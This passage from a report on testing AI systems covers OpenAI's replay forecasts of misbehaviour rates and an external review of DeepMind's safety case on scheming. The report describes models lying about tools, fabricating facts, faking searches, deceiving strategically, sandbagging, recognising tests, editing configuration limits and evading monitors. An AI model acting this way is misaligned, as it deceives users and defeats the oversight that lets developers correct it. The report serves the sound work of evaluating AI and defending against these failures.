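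Partial results were more favourable. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate needs confirmation.

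The paper offers several reasons why strong test scores led to so little visible benefit. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have increased the benefit.

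Another difference is that a question test measures how often a model answers correctly, whereas the trial measured how much a model adds to what a beginner can do with a search engine. The gain could be larger with newer models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Forecasts from real conversations

A developer with a chatbot in use can test its next model on users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

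For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
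| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the forecasts.

The forecasts were more accurate about whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of 12, while OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted seven.

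The assumption that rates would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the new rates better than the previous model's rates did in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accurate forecasting, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The replays are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

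To find the causes of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. The users' messages then came from the right period, so any remaining difference had to come from how the replay ran the model. Flaws in the replay setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the ChatGPT environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between these similar models.

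Copying the environment is hardest for agents, because their tools can read and change real files. Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the tool responses for OpenAI's internal coding agents. They then showed a judging model one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model had the original code and records of earlier tool calls, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

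Replays also reduce the problem of models recognising tests. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replays was close to that for real conversations. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, with some loss of accuracy. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data.

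Rare failures are still hard to detect by replaying conversations. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, there is a 90% chance that a million replays will miss it. Developers could replay a larger share of the risky conversations and correct the results for this oversampling, as in the crash simulations for Autoware.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

The replays estimate the rates of known kinds of misbehaviour, but developers also want to know how likely a new kind is. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability, which biologists use for undiscovered species, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 2,000 sessions with an agent have produced nine kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is about 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

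If a developer recalculates an ordinary 95% upper bound after every session and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, the bound will be too low more than 5% of the time, because every check is another chance for error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

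The method limits how often new failures occur but not how much damage they do. It also depends on a tester who recognises a failure on sight. In the GPT-4o trial, for example, a flattering answer that got a thumbs-up would have counted as a success.

### What field data lacks

Data from real use often has no reference that is independent of the system. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm can prompt doctors to do both, so a false alarm may be recorded as correct. Septic patients whom nobody treated count as not septic. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old version's alarms may already have affected the earlier rates.

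People who score outputs can apply different standards. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose AI agent conducts interviews. Three trainers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, and the rate of critical failures ranged from zero to 11.1% across batches. Suppose one trainer flags 4% of recordings and a stricter one would flag 8% of the same recordings. If the stricter trainer takes over in the week of a software update, the update will seem to have doubled the failure rate. The firm could estimate such differences because two of the trainers both scored recordings in nine of the batches.

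Conditions also change during use. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI had changed its system prompts during that time, and users' requests had changed too. A comparison of the weeks before and after a release therefore can't isolate the effect of the model. The laboratory trial could isolate the effect of access to language models because it assigned access at random and both groups worked during the same weeks.

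Field records don't contain every failure. The ChatGPT data left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The grader can also miss failures, and comparing forecasts with results won't reveal this if the same grader was used for both. If 200 replies in 100,000 contain a lie and the grader detects half of them, an otherwise accurate forecast will match the observed rate of 100 in 100,000, although the true rate is twice as high. To detect this error, people need to check a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

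## Expert review of a safety argument built on behavioural tests

A developer can't wait for data from real use to find out whether a new model could cause a catastrophe, so it has to draw a conclusion from tests. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out such conclusions in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

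In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised this argument as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a model, but concluded that it had important gaps.

### The argument and its tests

The safety case doesn't try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro has good aims. It argues that the model couldn't cause severe harm even with bad ones, and it has two premises:

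1. To cause severe harm while working inside the company, a model with bad aims would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to get around oversight unnoticed) and at least basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first premise relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind considered three ways a model could cause harm, by sabotaging code, research or the company's decisions. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

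The second premise relies on black-box tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model handles customer-support tickets and can work faster by breaking the company's rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In the situational-awareness test, "Max Tokens", a configuration file limits the model's answers to a shorter length than the task needs, so the model has to notice the limit and change the file.

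DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at each test. The model never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness tests, and its highest success rate on the other three was 42%. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. On the other two, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to human performance.

By the rule of three, 50 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%. A model that notices and removes a restriction 5% of the time would do so about 50 times in 1,000 tasks.

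### How the six reviewers worked

Each of the six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so as not to influence each other. Two reviewers then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. The team also read the literature DeepMind cited, looked for other routes to harm and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the conclusion.

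The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop. It requires them to look for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might not hold. They also set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because the people who write a safety case tend to favour its conclusion. This approach finds weaknesses efficiently, but it doesn't produce a balanced estimate of the risk.

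The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. They couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is the stricter of the two.

### Whether severe harm needs both abilities

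DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They then looked for people who had caused such harm under ordinary oversight without unusual stealth.

The reviewers give two main examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so only the CrowdStrike example fully supports their point.

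Both incidents were accidents, whereas a saboteur would need some stealth to make a harmful change look routine. But the CrowdStrike incident contradicts the claim in DeepMind's argument that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. It also makes it doubtful that a saboteur with access to an important system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

A model's surroundings can also supply what the model lacks. If an engineer pastes a network plan and passwords into the prompt, the model doesn't need the ability to discover them. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind mainly tested the base model, while the deployed system might add memory, tools and access to internal documents. The tests did include software that helped the model plan and reflect, but most lasted only one session, so they couldn't show what a model with memory might learn over several weeks.

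The reviewers also doubted the "at least one" in the second premise. The harm supposedly requires both abilities, so DeepMind has to be right about the absence of only one. But as with redundant programs, the second set of tests adds little protection if both sets would fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests and holding back.

### How much the failed tests support the claim

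The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check essentially the same thing: whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other involves finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. DeepMind's account of situational awareness also includes knowing facts about language models and seeking new information, but the safety case contains no argument that the tests cover these.

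The stealth tests are weak in a different way, because several also depend on skills other than stealth. A model might do badly at "Strategic Rule Breaking" because it plans poorly, and "Decision Sabotage", one of the tests with a higher success rate, partly measures persuasion. The reviewers gave most weight to two tests. In one, the model has to tamper with something and remove the traces. In the other, it has to word forbidden content so that a monitoring program doesn't detect it.

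To weigh the results, the reviewers asked whether each one would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave verdicts in words, because they considered numerical estimates too subjective:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth in these tasks | moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | weak |
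| It doesn't reliably show the aware behaviour that these tasks measure | moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | weak |

The argument is weaker where it moves from the tasks to the deployed model. The reviewers found that the safety case cited test results as direct support for its claims, without explaining why failing an artificial task shows that the model would also fail in the company's real systems.

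They also argue that black-box tests alone could never give enough assurance for a decision this critical. Systems that can cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, which testing can't demonstrate for the reasons given by Littlewood and Strigini and by Butler and Finelli. DeepMind didn't claim to have met that figure, but it set no other target, so a reader can't tell how strong the evidence would have to be.

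### DeepMind's caveats and its later use of the argument

DeepMind had anticipated many of these objections. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten of them as already noted by the company:

- The tests may be too hard or too specific, and may not carry over to the sabotage of code or research.
- Better supporting software, deliberate underperformance or recognition of the test could mean that the model can do more than its scores suggest.
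- The human comparison groups were small and gave noisy results.
- A model may work faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, or write code that people can't understand.
- Companies may supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees, partly to save money.

DeepMind and the reviewers therefore disagree mainly about what these weaknesses imply. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers reply that a developer that leaves a defeater unresolved must estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable, and DeepMind did neither.

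Google DeepMind describes this approach as experimental. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks, calls the capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. By that description, the reviewers judged a research method by the standards of a finished engineering process.

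But Google DeepMind has also relied on the argument in practice. Before the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model had solved three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, which it took as evidence that the model wasn't capable enough in either area. The conclusion may well have been right, but the reviewers' objections also apply to this inference.

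Such results also become outdated quickly. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported success rates of almost 100% on three awareness tests, including "Max Tokens", that no other model had solved consistently. Results on other tests were uneven, so the model stayed below DeepMind's alert threshold. If a model stays below this threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level. The reviewers question this assumption because situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful and developers are working to increase it.

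The uneven results are also slight evidence against the reviewers' grouping of the tests. Judging by their names, the three newly solved tests are all among the nine about configuration files. If all nine measured a single ability, a model that had it should do well on all of them. The tests probably overlap a great deal but aren't interchangeable.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it reviews safety cases before external launches when a model reaches a relevant critical capability level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published ten days before the date on the external review, includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers this version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

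### What a failed task shows about ability

A success is usually good evidence of ability, unless the system used a shortcut. A failure shows inability only if the task represents the ability in question, the system had a fair chance to succeed, and it tried.

The first condition is easiest to meet when the task is simpler than the harmful act and anyone capable of the act could also do the task. DeepMind reasons this way about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take people several hours. Real research involves much more, so a model that does badly on these tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress substantially. Failure on a task that is harder than the harmful act, or that needs unrelated skills, gives no such assurance. Even a well-chosen task stops being useful once models succeed at it. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of a good human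 solution, so DeepMind's conclusion depended on having set its alert threshold above the model's score.

To give the model a fair chance, a test should provide suitable tools, clear instructions and enough attempts. These should match what the model would have in deployment, including any help from people. In DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges about single steps of an attack but none of 13 that required a complete attack. This is evidence that the model couldn't carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence of how much it would help a skilled attacker who could take over whenever it got stuck.

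A model's effort is particularly hard to establish in tests of situational awareness. A model that failed them on purpose would first have to recognise that it was in a test, which is itself situational awareness. Evaluators would therefore see failure both from a model that lacks the ability and from one that has enough of it to hide it. One way to distinguish the two is to train the model briefly on the test tasks, which exposed a sandbagging model in the UK AISI study.

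A calculation shows how doubts about the three conditions add up. Suppose that evaluators see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that each condition holds with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. A capable model then passes a test 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, while an incapable one always fails. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.2 × 0.49) / (0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 1) = 11%.

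Further failures lower this figure, but only if the tests are independent:

| Independent tests, all failed | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 11 | 0.01% |

Counting three distinct tests instead of eleven therefore raises the estimated probability that the model is capable from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 35. A cause that affects every test at once weakens the evidence more. If there is a 20% chance that a capable model would hold back throughout the evaluation, this probability can't fall below 4.8%, however many tests the model fails.

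### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on black-box tests covers how to run them in much more detail than what to conclude from them. The 2020 ISO/IEC technical report covers five black-box methods: metamorphic testing; combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of input values; back-to-back testing, which compares two systems on the same inputs; A/B testing, which compares two versions statistically; and exploratory testing, in which testers choose each test based on earlier results.

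NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments until March 31 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for evaluating language models. It acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

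A second document, AI 800-3 by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), concerns the uncertainty of benchmark scores. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the performance of each AI model. In a simple model of this kind, the probability p of a right answer follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

An AI model with an ability of 2 would correctly answer 88% of questions of difficulty 0 and half of those of difficulty 2. NIST applied the approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Greater precision about benchmark performance can't show that the benchmark represents the ability that a safety case is about.

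In August NIST released another draft for comment, AI 200-2, on choosing tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one test for every purpose. This could help with the first of the three conditions, since evaluators would have to decide what they want to know before choosing a task.

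NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published a best-practice document in July that explicitly excludes interpreting results. It also excludes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and evaluations of agents, for which it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other work. DeepMind's safety case depends on both interpretation and agent tests, so a developer could follow the document closely and still draw conclusions from tests in the way the reviewers criticised.

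Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers specify the exact system and deployment a safety case covers, and explain why each test result supports the claim attached to it. They also want developers to publish how they chose their pass thresholds and what they did to detect or prevent deliberate underperformance. Developers should say in advance what evidence would overturn the conclusion and which changes to the model or its use would invalidate the safety case.
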